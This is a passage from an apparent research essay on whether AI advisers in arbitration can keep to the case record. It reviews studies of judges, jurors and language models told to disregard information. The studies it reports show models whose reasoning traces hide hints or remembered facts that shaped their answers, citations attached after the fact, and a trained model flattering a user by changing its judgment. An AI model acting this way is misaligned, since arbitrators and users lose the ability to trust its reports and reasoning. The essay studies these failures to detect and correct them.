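*LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of consultations about Chinese civil cases, gave three advanced models questions from laypeople that left out details essential to the outcome. The models told the user that something was missing only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time. They predicted the verdict outright in 34.4% to 41.3% of cases. In another 19.7% to 32.0%, they gave general advice without discussing how the missing details mattered.

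In one unemployment case that Afane and colleagues describe, an employer cuts a worker's pay from $35 an hour to $25, and the worker quits within a week. Under Colorado's rules, the pay cut must have been unreasonable and the worker must have objected to it. The description does not mention an objection. Most readers would assume that the worker complained before quitting, but an adjudicator has to ask whether that happened.

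Missing facts are also a bigger problem for some parties than for others. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks use facts that lawyers have already selected and organized, whereas people without lawyers often leave out facts that matter. Jeffrey Rowe, the prisoner who could not get a medical expert, was in roughly this position. If an adviser fills such gaps by assuming typical facts, it may help or harm the unrepresented party, and neither side will know.

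However, it isn't always clear whether the record is silent. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether statements followed from real confidentiality agreements. A statement counted as supported only if it could not be false while the agreement was true. With the simplest prompt, the models' most common error was to call a statement supported when it needed an extra assumption. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 20.3% of all cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 12.1% and a small Llama model in 30.4%.

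Some of these errors occur because the standard is strict. One agreement covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Under Wang and colleagues' labels, it does not follow that spoken information may be covered, because the agreement never says that speech is a form of disclosure. Few lawyers would hesitate to make that inference, and Thayer argued that no one can reason from evidence without making inferences like it. Two annotators disagreed on 19% of the labels, mostly over whether a statement was supported or needed something more, which is much the same question that divided the judges in *Ross*.

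Wang and colleagues also had the models translate the agreements into formal logic and write out any assumptions as separate statements. When Claude judged the formulas itself, it overstated what the agreements supported in 8.9% of cases. A logic program did so in 3.9%, because it can use only written assumptions. The program was less accurate overall (74.5% against 83.0%), and translation errors were common. But written assumptions are useful in a dispute because both parties can read them and object.

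### Treating silence as evidence

Models can also mishandle a gap by treating something missing from the record as nonexistent. Thakur and colleagues asked models how much protection copper horse armor gives in Minecraft and supplied documents written before the item existed. Qwen3-32B replied that the armor was not a recognized item and so gave no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and do not count it as abstention. The equivalent in the rain dispute would be an adviser who sees no diary entry for March 17 and reports that work went ahead that day. That inference is sometimes fair, for instance if the foreman wrote up the diary every evening, but the adviser should present it as an inference and identify the evidence for the foreman's habit.

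The study also includes some of the few recent results for closed models, though only smaller ones. The models could use both the retrieved documents and their own knowledge, but neither contained the answer. GPT-5 mini admitted that it did not know in 70.3% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 71.3% and GPT-4.1 mini in 33.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 87.7% with its reasoning mode off, but attempted only 78.7% of the questions whose answers were in the documents. Across all 27 models, newer ones were no better at admitting ignorance than older ones. The study does not include the largest closed models of late 2026, so these rates may not hold for them.

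Letting the models search again made them less likely to decline to answer. On average, they declined in 56.4% of cases after one search and 46.4% when they could request up to two more rounds, while accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed. GPT-OSS-120B at first declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then found a page about Magma Cubes and answered from that. An adviser with a search tool could make the same mistake inside a case file of several thousand pages. If it found no diary entry for March 17, it might use one from a neighbouring site. A check for information from outside the record would miss this error because the entry is in the record.

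### Listing the missing facts first

Simply telling a model to hold back can go too far. When Afane and colleagues used more elaborate prompts, including explicit instructions to withhold a decision if information was missing, the systems began to withhold decisions in clear cases too. The researchers did better with a method they call SPEC, which makes the system complete a checklist before it decides. It extracts the legal requirements R from the statutes and the agency's guide, and the facts F from the claim. It then lists the gaps:

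G = {r in R : the facts in F do not satisfy r}

The system decides a case only if no required facts are missing, and otherwise reports what is missing. It was 89% accurate overall on a mix of clear cases and cases with gaps. This is strong evidence that models can detect missing facts when the procedure requires them to check. However, Colorado's agency has an official guide to what adjudicators must establish, and a construction contract rarely comes with one. The arbitrator would have to write the list of required facts or let the parties agree on it.

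*Thomson* (2026) describes a way to score how well a model identifies missing information. In one test question, a goat has injured two farmhands, and the description omits who owned the goat and which state's law applies. A model earns credit for identifying those two gaps and loses more for overlooking one than for raising an unnecessary question. This method suits an adviser better than counting how often it says "I don't know", because the arbitrator needs to know what to ask the parties.

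When the record is silent, the right next step depends on the tribunal. An unemployment agency can phone the claimant. In a documents-only arbitration, a party that fails to prove a point it had to prove usually loses on that point, so the arbitrator can decide the case even though the record leaves the fact unsettled. For the twelve-day claim, the adviser should report that the diary supports five days and that the other seven rest on the contractor's assertion, rather than answer "I don't know" to the whole claim.

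## Experiments in which people and models are told to disregard what they know

Altering the record can show that outside knowledge affects an answer, but it doesn't keep that knowledge out. The easiest way to exclude it would be to tell the adviser to ignore what it knows. Courts often ask this of people. A judge may have to decide a case without relying on a document she has read and excluded, and jurors who hear something improper are usually told to disregard it. American courts generally presume that judges and jurors can do this. Their actual performance is a more realistic baseline for an AI adviser than perfect compliance.

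### Judges who had to ignore what they had read

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave state and federal judges at five conferences questionnaires that each described several invented cases. Some judges read only the admissible evidence. Others read the same evidence plus something the law required them to ignore, and in most of the cases they first ruled on whether to admit it. The table compares the two groups.

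| Information to ignore | Decision | Did not see it | Saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with a lawyer | Found for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
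| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search turned up | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession taken after the suspect asked for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The settlement demands concerned a teacher who had lost an arm in a road accident. The questionnaire included a reminder that settlement talks are not evidence, but the demands still influenced the judges' awards. A few very large awards inflate the averages. The median fell only from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand, and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one.

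In the third case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit, but a tape recorded him telling his lawyer that he had never asked for one. Judges who ruled the tape privileged decided in his favor about half as often as judges who didn't know about it. They did so only slightly more often than the few judges who ordered the tape's disclosure, 25% of whom decided in his favor, so excluding the tape made little difference to the result.

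The effect of the old fraud convictions was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. In the last two cases, Wistrich and colleagues found no significant effect, even though the confession included a detail that the police had not given the suspect. But the groups were small, and in the search case the experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points. The judges may therefore have been slightly influenced.

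It is unclear why the judges did so much better in those two cases. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges take more care over decisions an appeals court is likely to review. Judges may have a rule of thumb for police officers who say they smelled drugs, so the outcome of the search would have little effect. Or judges who knew about the confession may have compensated by demanding more certainty from the other evidence. If the rule of thumb explains the result, an AI adviser might also do better with a fixed checklist than with an instruction to ignore something.

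Alternatively, the judges may have been able to ignore the information but chosen not to because they wanted a just result. Wistrich and colleagues reply that no sense of justice explains why judges would award less after a low demand and more after a high one. This argument is convincing for the damages but less so for the tape, since a judge who knows a claim is false may not want to reward it.

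Some judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case involving the tape. The paper similarly recommends that one judge handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence and another decide the case. For an AI adviser, the equivalent is to delete the excluded page before the model reads the file.

### Jurors and the reasons they are given

Researchers have studied jurors far more than judges. Steblay and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. The passages quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* describe the remaining effect as small but "quite robust".

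Whether jurors follow an instruction to disregard evidence seems to depend partly on the reason the judge gives. According to the summary by Doob, Finlay and colleagues (2007) in *Criminological Highlights*, jurors complied better when the judge called the evidence unreliable, irrelevant or hearsay, and worse when the judge gave no reason, cited an unexplained technicality, or said only that the evidence was illegally obtained. Jurors seem unwilling to give up evidence they believe is informative. Instructions to disregard extra-record information may therefore work poorly, because the usual objection to a weather station's figures, for example, is that the parties had no chance to answer them, not that they are wrong.

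Striking evidence may also be harder to disregard. In two experiments, Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that mock jurors managed to ignore inadmissible evidence when it was neutral but not when it was unusual.

In a later series of experiments, *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) tested two kinds of inadmissible evidence. They asked 1,432 Americans to decide whether a man had stolen $5,200 from his employer's safe. The case was deliberately ambiguous, and the odds they report imply about 56% guilty verdicts without any inadmissible evidence. To the researchers' surprise, telling participants about the man's criminal past did not significantly raise this figure in any of the five versions they tried. A recording from an illegal phone tap, in which he admitted the theft, raised it to about 94%.

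Engel and colleagues then tried four ways to undo the effect of the recording:

- A plain instruction to disregard it brought guilty verdicts down to about 82%.
- An explanation that the phone tap had violated the man's constitutional rights brought them down to about 83%.
- A warning that such information is hard to ignore, with a request to make an effort, brought them down to about 75%.
- A 50-cent bonus for reaching the same verdict as most people who had not heard the recording also brought them down to about 75%.

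All four helped, but none returned verdicts to 56%. The bonus comes closest to a record-bound adviser's task, which is to work out what someone without the information would decide. The legal explanation worked no better than the plain instruction, which fits the earlier finding that jurors are reluctant to give up evidence just because it is illegal.

These participants answered an online survey alone and did not deliberate, so real juries may behave differently. Still, the experiments all show that an instruction can weaken the effect of strong evidence but rarely removes it.

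### Telling models to use only what they knew before 2023

Waiting to see whether an AI model's forecasts come true takes months or years. Researchers can test forecasting sooner by asking about past events and telling the model to ignore what it knows and pretend it is still, say, 2022. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this pretence with true ignorance, where the outcome came after the model's training data ended.

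One experiment tested nine models on 477 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had been settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model had probably seen the answers. The other 276 or so were meant to have been settled after the latest cutoff. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, when none of the questions had been settled. If the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on both groups.

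Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gives, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on March 17. If it rains, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it stays dry, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

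Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on the older questions and about 0.24 on the newer ones, the latter hardly better than always saying 50%. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups of questions.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that elections and wars are harder for models to set aside because so many people wrote about them. If so, an instruction might work reasonably well in a dispute between two small firms, where the model has little outside information to disregard, and badly in one that made national news.

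Even the 91% may overstate how well the instruction worked. A model can worsen its score by sounding less sure, without returning to the forecast it would have made in ignorance. For example, a model that knows an event happened might lower its forecast from 98% to 65%, which scores a believable 0.12. If it would have said 30% in ignorance, the outcome is still influencing its answer. To pass the test, a record-bound adviser must give the same answer whatever it has learned about the case, and matching average scores can't establish that.

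With the instruction in place, the three models built for reasoning did worse than the other six, with a gap of 0.086 compared with 0.064. The gaps rose slightly, to 0.097 and 0.067, when the models were asked to reason step by step before answering. Li and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' larger gap to reinforcement learning, which they think teaches models to write compliant reasoning that still leads to the remembered answer. Their data don't test this. Some of the reasoning models may have been larger and remembered more, which could also explain the difference.

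### Reasoning that looked compliant

An arbitrator might hope to catch a model using forbidden knowledge by reading its reasoning trace. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check traces for information that a writer could have known only after the start of 2023. It found no such information in 98.8% of traces from reasoning models and 98.2% of traces from other models. Human reviewers checked a sample of 36 traces and agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time, so checking errors probably don't explain the result.

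In some reasoning traces, the use of later knowledge was easy to spot. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and mentioned that Turkey's and Hungary's parliaments had ratified the accession. Other traces were harder to judge. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 4%, after a trace that described such ceasefires as rare and suggested 10–20% as a starting point. The low figure could reflect knowledge of what happened or an ordinary judgment that neither side was ready to stop, and a reader could not tell which from that trace alone. Li and colleagues could detect the influence only by comparing scores across many questions, which an arbitrator with a single case cannot do. In other experiments, too, written reasoning sometimes omitted what influenced an answer.

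### Were the later questions just harder?

The models might have done worse on the newer questions because those questions were harder. To address this possibility, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, all from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered most or all of that period, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204.

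On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek isn't simply the better forecaster. Each model's score also worsened sharply around its own cutoff date, and the two dates differ. General difficulty can't easily explain either result.

The comparison has weaknesses. It involves only two models, and the paper does not state how many questions came from that quarter. By the paper's own sorting rule, those questions should belong to neither the older group nor the newer one. DeepSeek may also have gained from more recent background news without having seen the outcomes. That possibility matters less here than it would in a test of how well models remember outcomes, because the instruction ruled out all news after 2022 and DeepSeek would have broken it by using either kind of information.

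Human forecasters provide a second check. Li and colleagues found that people's predictions from each question's first two weeks scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a gap of 0.011. The paper compares this with a gap of 0.13 for models, which appears to be the gap without the instruction. With the instruction, the models' gap was roughly 0.07, still about six times the human one. Together, the two checks make leaked knowledge a much better explanation than difficulty, although the exact size of the leak remains uncertain.

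### Hindsight in financial forecasts

The same problem affects finance, where researchers test trading strategies on past data. A model that remembers how a company's shares moved will seem to have predicted the movement. Li and colleagues cite *The Memorization Problem*, a 2025 paper by Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues on economic forecasts, as evidence that models benefit from leaked knowledge in such tests.

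In the DatedGPT comparison, models trained on later text predicted past returns better. This is cleaner evidence because nobody had to ask the models to forget anything. For forecasting tests, Li and colleagues recommend using only events that came after every model's training cutoff. An arbitrator could sometimes do something similar by choosing an adviser whose training ended before the dispute arose.

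### Earlier scores and other things in the prompt

In the forecasting study, the forbidden knowledge was in the model's weights. It can also be in its context, for example when someone forgets to delete an excluded page.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) studied a common case, in which a model grades a text after seeing an earlier score. They had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the prompt, they included a short note that the text was a revision, with its attempt number and the score it had supposedly received in an earlier evaluation. They had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

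Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when the prompt contained the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's marks fell by 0.71 on average and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's marks fell by 0.41 and its pass rate by 14 points. Llama-3.3-70B's marks barely changed. The note had three parts, so the score alone may not have caused the drop. The prompt also gave no indication that the score was random, and a human grader might reasonably take a colleague's low mark as a hint that something was wrong.

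Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 could ignore the note when told to. They added a warning that the earlier scores and attempt numbers "MUST NOT influence your judgment". The table shows the average marks for one summary.

| Prompt | Without the note | With the note | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 |
| With the warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 |

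The warning did not reduce the drop in marks caused by the note. It made GPT-4.1 more generous whether or not the note was there, which brought the marks closer to their original level without removing the note's influence. With the warning, the size of the earlier score also stopped mattering, so a previous mark of 1 lowered the new mark no more than a previous mark of 3.9 did. Someone who checked only whether the size of the earlier score mattered would have wrongly concluded that the warning had worked.

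The warning did seem to work on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages by whether they complied with a set of rules. Without the warning, adding a wrong label from an earlier check to the prompt lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% both with and without the wrong label. GPT-4.1 still switched to the wrong label in 4.3% of the cases it would otherwise have got right, compared with 10.2% when there was no warning. The two tasks differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why the warning helped in only one of them. An operator would have to test it on the adviser's intended work.

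A more specific warning helped in another experiment. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested whether models notice when an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. The models could always see descriptions of both standards, and in some runs they also saw a line from an official-looking list of replacements. When the list omitted the replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught one of 24 outdated citations, down from 23, and GPT-5.5 caught nine, also down from 23. When warned that the list was incomplete, three of the four models caught most of the citations they had missed with the incomplete list, but their false alarms also returned.

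That warning was true, described a particular defect, and left the models with other evidence to use. Jurors also comply better when a judge tells them what is wrong with the evidence. The comparison is limited because the models were learning to distrust a source, and an accurate rainfall figure from outside the record has no defect to warn about.

### Secret words and overcorrection

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, models had to write a story without revealing a secret word. A reader, usually the same model, then saw two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular secret word. For five of the seven main models, the reader was right 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

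The researchers then told the writers to avoid any theme or image connected with the word. For most models, the reader did worse than chance, with accuracy as low as 8.8% for GPT-5.4. The writers had avoided the word so thoroughly that the other story looked like a better match. One model told to hide "patience" wrote about a man smashing a plate and speeding down a highway. Anyone who knew to reverse the reader's choices could still recover much of the information.

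An adviser that tries to ignore a fact could overcorrect in the same way. Told to disregard a weather report of a very wet March, it might doubt every rain stoppage in the diary and award four days instead of five. The outside fact would still have changed the result, but in the other direction. There is weak evidence that people do this too. When Engel and colleagues asked participants to try to set aside a colleague's remark about the defendant's past conviction, they were less likely to give guilty verdicts than people who had never heard it. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

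The models' short jokes revealed nothing about the secret word, largely because the models told the same few jokes whatever the word was, and most models' five-paragraph essays revealed little. Limiting an adviser to short answers in a fixed format would not necessarily make it safer, because the earlier scores changed the grade even though a grade is only one number. A short answer can hide a secret that is irrelevant to the task, but outside facts about a dispute are usually very relevant.

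### Comparing people and models

People and models both comply only partly when told to disregard what they know. The best instructions in the phone-tap experiment removed about half of the recording's effect on verdicts, and the instruction to models removed 48% of the gap in forecasting. These figures can't be compared directly, because one measures guilty verdicts and the other measures accuracy on hundreds of questions. None of these experiments gave people and models the same task, so they can't show whether people or models are better at disregarding information.

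Judges and models differ more clearly in what can be done about the problem. Judges who have heard a privileged tape can step aside, as some in Wistrich and colleagues' study said they would, but a model usually can't tell an arbitrator that it should step aside. However, an operator can delete a page and run the model again, which is impossible with a judge who has heard a tape. Instructions therefore matter most for knowledge in the model's weights, which the operator can't delete so easily. The forecasting study is the most direct evidence on that case.

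### How far forecasting resembles deciding a case

The 52% figure from forecasting is a poor estimate for arbitration, because the forecasting models had no case file to use instead of what they remembered. An adviser on the rain dispute has a diary to read, and models shown a single clear document mostly follow it. The forecasting result is more relevant when the file is thin or the two sides' evidence is evenly balanced, because memory can then affect the answer more.

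The two cases also differ in what the model is likely to remember. Each forecasting question had a public answer that had probably appeared in the model's training data. In the rain dispute, a model is more likely to have related information, such as the city's rainfall or the contractor's reputation. An instruction to ignore that information might be easier to follow because the memory is weaker, or harder because the model does not connect the information with the instruction. The study tested only remembered outcomes, so it doesn't show which is true.

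The instructions also differ. "Use only knowledge from before 2023" excludes everything after a date, including general background. An arbitrator's instruction has to exclude facts about the contractor and month in the case but let the model use what it knows about concrete. The model therefore has to sort its knowledge by subject, and even judges disagree about where to draw that line.

In some cases, though, the legal question is a forecast. Suppose the contract allows extra time only for weather that an experienced contractor could not have expected when it signed. The arbitrator must judge how likely a wet March seemed then, while knowing how March turned out. The judges in the police-search case faced the same kind of problem and showed no clear sign of hindsight bias, but the models in the forecasting study did show it. For this kind of question, an arbitrator would do better to use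 a model whose training ended before the parties signed the contract, and to ask the parties for rainfall records from earlier years.

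## Tests of whether citations and written reasoning reveal outside knowledge

Instructions don't reliably keep a model's outside knowledge out of its answers, so an arbitrator may hope to detect that knowledge by reading any citations to the file and reasoning trace in the adviser's output. Both appear to show how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested how reliably they do.

### Support and use

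Suppose the adviser in the rain dispute writes that rain stopped work on five days and cites the site diary. The arbitrator opens the diary, counts five entries and is satisfied. But the model may have remembered the number from a news report and then cited the diary, which supports the claim but isn't where the model got it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally affected the statement. It calls a citation "post-rationalized" if the model attached it to an answer it already had.

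Where the model got the number can matter even if the diary does show five days. It matters less if the arbitrator reads the diary and reaches an independent view, because the decision then rests on the record. But people use advisers on long files partly to avoid rereading everything, and a citation shows only the page the model cited. A model that got its answer from outside the record may have passed over a delivery note that contradicts it.

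### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had written and cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage, and asked the question again. The model should not cite a passage for a phrase that appears there without factual context.

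Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage came from an unrelated document, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

These figures lack a control, because a model might cite the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage without the planted words:

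effect of planting = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

For relevant passages that the model had not cited before, the effect was 9% to 15% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on one set based on other web pages. The control mattered most for passages the model had already cited for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted any citation of those passages, the raw rate was 79% to 90%, but the rate without planting was 100%. The two studies used different models and scored the answers differently, so the lower figures are not evidence that models have improved since 2024.

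In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more.

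The planting test shows that a model can cite a passage because its words match the answer. It does not show that the answer came from memory, because the article on Ledger was in the context throughout and the model may well have read the answer there. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that, once the words are in the cartoon summary, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

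### Changing the fact itself

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured memory more directly. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They then replaced it with a false number throughout the passages and asked the question again. As in the knowledge-conflict experiments, they took the false number in the new answer as a sign that the model had used the passages, and the original number as a sign that it had relied on memory.

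One test covered six open-weight models, with 800 questions each. The share of claims that came from memory rather than the passages rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% in the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, 15.7%. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a missing citation is not a useful sign that a claim came from memory.

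Abbas and colleagues tested whether software could check the citations. They used a common kind of checker, a smaller model that judges whether a passage supports a statement. It averaged 0.51 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer.

That explanation fits ordinary files better than their experiment. They removed the original number from the passages, so the citations could not agree with the remembered answers. In Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory, the cited passage never contained the number the model gave. A plain text search would have caught all 35, so the checker's mistake was misreading the passages. But when the diary and the model's memory both contain the number five, even a perfect checker would approve the citation, because the diary supports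 the claim.

### AI graders with an incomplete list

A more capable model might make a better checker. The four graders in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, which had to spot outdated technical standards, offer a related test. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote one wrong answer and three correct ones:

- **Wrong.** The answer cites the old standard after its replacement.
- **New standard.** The answer cites the replacement.
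- **Earlier date.** The answer cites the old standard, but the question asks about a time when it was still in force.
- **Update only.** The answer cites an older standard that a newer one amended but did not replace.

The correct answers show which graders object to anything old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 wrong answers, but also 43 of the 48 correct answers with an earlier date.

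When given a correct entry from a list of replacements, the four main graders caught 47 or 48 of the wrong answers, as a simple lookup would have. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the list, so it showed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The graders could still read descriptions of both the outdated standard and its replacement. The table covers those 24 cases.

| Grader | Caught without any list | Caught with the incomplete list | Misses with no objection at all | Reported a conflict when given that option |
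|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 23 of 23 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 15 of 15 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 13 of 15 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 24 of 24 | 3 |

The last column comes from a later run in which the graders could report that the list and the descriptions disagreed. Gemini often did, which suggests it had detected some of the conflicts it did not report earlier. Changing the list's wording from "in force" to the literally true "no replacement recorded" did not help; the graders still missed the cases they had stopped catching.

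An exhibit index could cause the same problem in an arbitration. If the index still lists the excluded weather printout as evidence, a grader might approve a citation to the printout even if the grader also has the arbitrator's exclusion order. These graders were checking whether a source was still valid. It is harder to check whether the adviser used the source, because the answer and the file may look the same either way.

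### Hints that traces leave out

A model's reasoning trace might reveal outside knowledge that its citations don't. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used this method in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

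Young ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

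The exact rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the grading more generous. Grading Young's data a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had chosen the same answer in a previous conversation, doing so 35.5% of the time. An assistant that keeps notes on past disputes could get a very similar hint from those notes.

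Models also often mentioned the hint in their reasoning traces but not in their final answers. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. An arbitrator who receives only the final answer would miss most of these admissions, so the file should also include the trace.

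A model that always disclosed hints might still not disclose what it remembers. A hint is a sentence in the prompt, so the model can cite it in its trace, but a fact in the weights has no visible source. The forecasting experiment in which models had to ignore later events is closer to the adviser's situation, and almost all the traces in that experiment looked compliant.

### Training models to disclose influences

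Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to train models to write more revealing traces. Their method rests on the idea that a good trace should let a reader predict what the model would have answered in different circumstances. With hints, it works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with a hint and again without it.
2. A second model reads the trace from the hinted version and predicts the answer without the hint.
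3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the hint's influence, until the second model predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
4. Training makes the informative traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

The researchers scored how well the second model identified both the answers that hints had changed and those they had not. The score rose by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B on general-knowledge questions. On a set of logic questions, the second model caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

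Prediction improved much less, by only about 2 points, when the altered question was a related one rather than the same question without a hint. Training also did little for hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The score for these hints rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. Outside knowledge in a dispute can easily resemble a hint against an answer, since a contractor's bad reputation is a reason not to believe its claim.

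The training rewards the model for disclosing what influenced its answer but does not discourage it from using that influence. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The trained model reasons that it was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers that it wasn't. An adviser would still break the rule if it used a remembered rainfall figure and disclosed this as openly, but the arbitrator could then reject the adjustment or put the figure to both parties.

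*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a finding from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon that penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Operators should therefore be wary of penalizing an adviser for mentioning outside facts in its reasoning.

### Altering the file and running the adviser again

A stronger check, which doesn't rely on the adviser's own account, is for the arbitrator's staff to change the cited fact in a copy of the file and run the adviser again in a new conversation. If the copied diary now records seven rain stoppages instead of five, the adviser should report seven. If it still reports five and nothing else in the copy supports that number, the number probably came from outside the record. The staff should also rerun the unaltered file several times, since some answers vary from run to run.

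Removing the passage, as Zhou and colleagues did, is easier than inserting a false number, and *ProvenAI* (2026), a framework for tracing evidence in AI answers, also measures a source's influence this way. But removal separates memory from reading less well. A false number makes the passage disagree with the model's memory. Without the passage, the model may give the same answer from memory or from another document, so an unchanged answer doesn't show which source it used the first time. Abbas and colleagues tested a method that removes passages in 64 random combinations and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 0.51, again close to random guessing.

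These tests take fairly little computing. Khan and Bhuyan scored 36,690 test cases on free cloud hardware, though with a small model and short passages. Testing a decision with 20 cited findings would take 84 runs if the original file and one altered file per finding were each run four times. Editing the files takes more care. Abbas and colleagues at first changed numbers in the passages but not in their titles, so the original answer was sometimes still visible, which roughly doubled their estimate of how often models used memory. In the rain dispute, the staff would also have to change every submission that quotes the diary's total.

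The false number should also be plausible. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. An adviser might reasonably doubt thirty stoppages, so seven would be a fairer test.

The check cannot test many findings, such as whether the foreman was honest, because they contain no number to change. In the study, 19% to 24% of the reruns gave neither the original number nor the false one. More seriously, the edit removes the agreement between record and memory that made the original citation suspicious. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any documents for 220 of the claims, and it followed the altered passage in 191 of those. This shows that the model would follow a document that conflicted with its memory, but not that it had relied on the document when the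 two agreed.

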